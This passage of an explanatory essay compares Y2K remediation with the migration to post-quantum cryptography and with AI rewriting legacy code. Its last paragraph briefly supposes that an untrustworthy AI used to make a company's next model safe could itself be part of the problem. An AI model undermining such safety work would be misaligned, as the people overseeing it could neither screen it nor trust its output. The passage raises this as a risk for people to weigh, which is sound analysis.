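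The TechRadar article, by a manager at the network-monitoring company Gigamon, argues that Y2K had a relatively well-defined scope, whereas organizations now have to find out where they use encryption. This overstates the contrast, since no federal agency had a complete inventory of its technology before Y2K either. Gigamon also has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells tools for finding encryption. Changing encryption does depend more on partners than Y2K repairs did, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method.

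In early December 2026 the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It warned that delay would expose sensitive information, raise costs and disrupt critical systems (gHale 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Its advice would be familiar to a Y2K manager, because it starts with an inventory and includes triage for equipment that nobody can patch (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so buyers may be adding to the problem, as programmers did when they kept writing two-digit years in the 1990s.

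R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that some of the NSA's six steps must be done in order. An agency can't issue new digital certificates, which prove a computer's identity, until it has set up the authorities that vouch for them. The institute, a think tank, expects agencies that try to "immediately finish" rather than "immediately begin" to cause outages. It also found that only 16 post-quantum products had the necessary federal certification by September. An agency could not fix that shortage by hiring programmers, just as Social Security could not have hurried the Treasury's part of a joint Y2K test.

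Few organizations have got far in moving to quantum-resistant encryption. A Gartner analyst told Daly that only about 15 percent of the companies Gartner works with had set aside money and begun. That may not be late by Y2K standards, since by IDC's figures Americans had done only 4 percent of their eventual Y2K spending four years before the rollover. But this job may take longer. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, which, counting from 2022, would be 2042 or later. Kelley (2026), in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*, reported in June that OMB, which had collected the quarterly Y2K reports, had ordered each federal agency to produce a migration plan.

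The new encryption may itself have a weakness, a problem that Y2K teams never had with four-digit years. In November Anthropic released mathematical results, found with AI, about the structured lattices on which two of the main American post-quantum standards depend. (A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions.) CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, identifies a new attack for quantum computers as the most important result. Against the current standards, this attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. But if designers responded to better attacks by using larger keys, they would gain much less security than they had expected.

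Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also stresses that the attack does not break the standards. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though nobody knows whether they can make it practical. CIRG still advises organizations to keep migrating, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer resources. It also recommends combining two methods that depend on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to defeat both, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace either one. A Y2K team was done with a program once it had expanded and tested the dates, whereas a team that replaces encryption has to expect to replace it again.

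### When AI does the programming

AI could also change how much old code a small team can replace and what that costs. Suppose a company uses AI to rewrite one of its own recent programs as 800,000 lines of new code, and the AI costs $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

The 15 cents a line covers only the AI, while Y2K's dollar a line, which would be about $1.90 in today's money, covered people's time for assessment, repair and testing. If an engineer costs $19,000 a month, today's equivalent of the $10,000 in the Y2K estimates, four engineers working for four months would add 38 cents a line.

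The Y2K figure of a dollar a line also covered every existing line, changed or not, while the 15 cents is for each line of new code. A company rewriting its own recent program would know far more about it than a bank in 1998 that had lost the source code and the people who understood it.

The dollar-a-line figure was also an early price. The LessWrong post about Y2K describes a forecast that a shortage of programmers would push the cost above $4 a line by 1998, but better tools cut it to a few pennies. The 15 cents in the example is more than that, but the AI would rewrite the whole program, while the old tools could only repair dates.

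AI would have helped most with the shortage of programmers. A new AI agent can read a million lines of COBOL without taking an experienced colleague away from work, which weakens one of the reasons behind Brooks's law. However, the agent still can't learn undocumented information by reading.

Testing would have limited how much time AI saved. If half of Gartner's thirty-month average was testing and AI had eliminated the rest, the job would still have taken fifteen months, so an organization that started in October 1998 would barely have finished. AI can also speed up testing, for instance by running the old and new programs on the same data and investigating every difference, but it could not have made a bank's partners ready for a joint test.

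If many organizations use the same AI model, they could also all make the same mistake, as they could if they used a Y2K conversion tool with a faulty rule. But experts could have checked a conversion tool's rules if its vendor had published them, and an AI model has no comparable list of rules.

During an AI crisis, the AI doing the programming might be part of the problem. A company that uses AI to make its next model safe, before it can tell whether that AI is trustworthy, takes a risk like the Federal Aviation Administration's when it gave unscreened contractors access to its code. The agency could have run background checks on its contractors, but the company would have no equivalent way to screen the AI.
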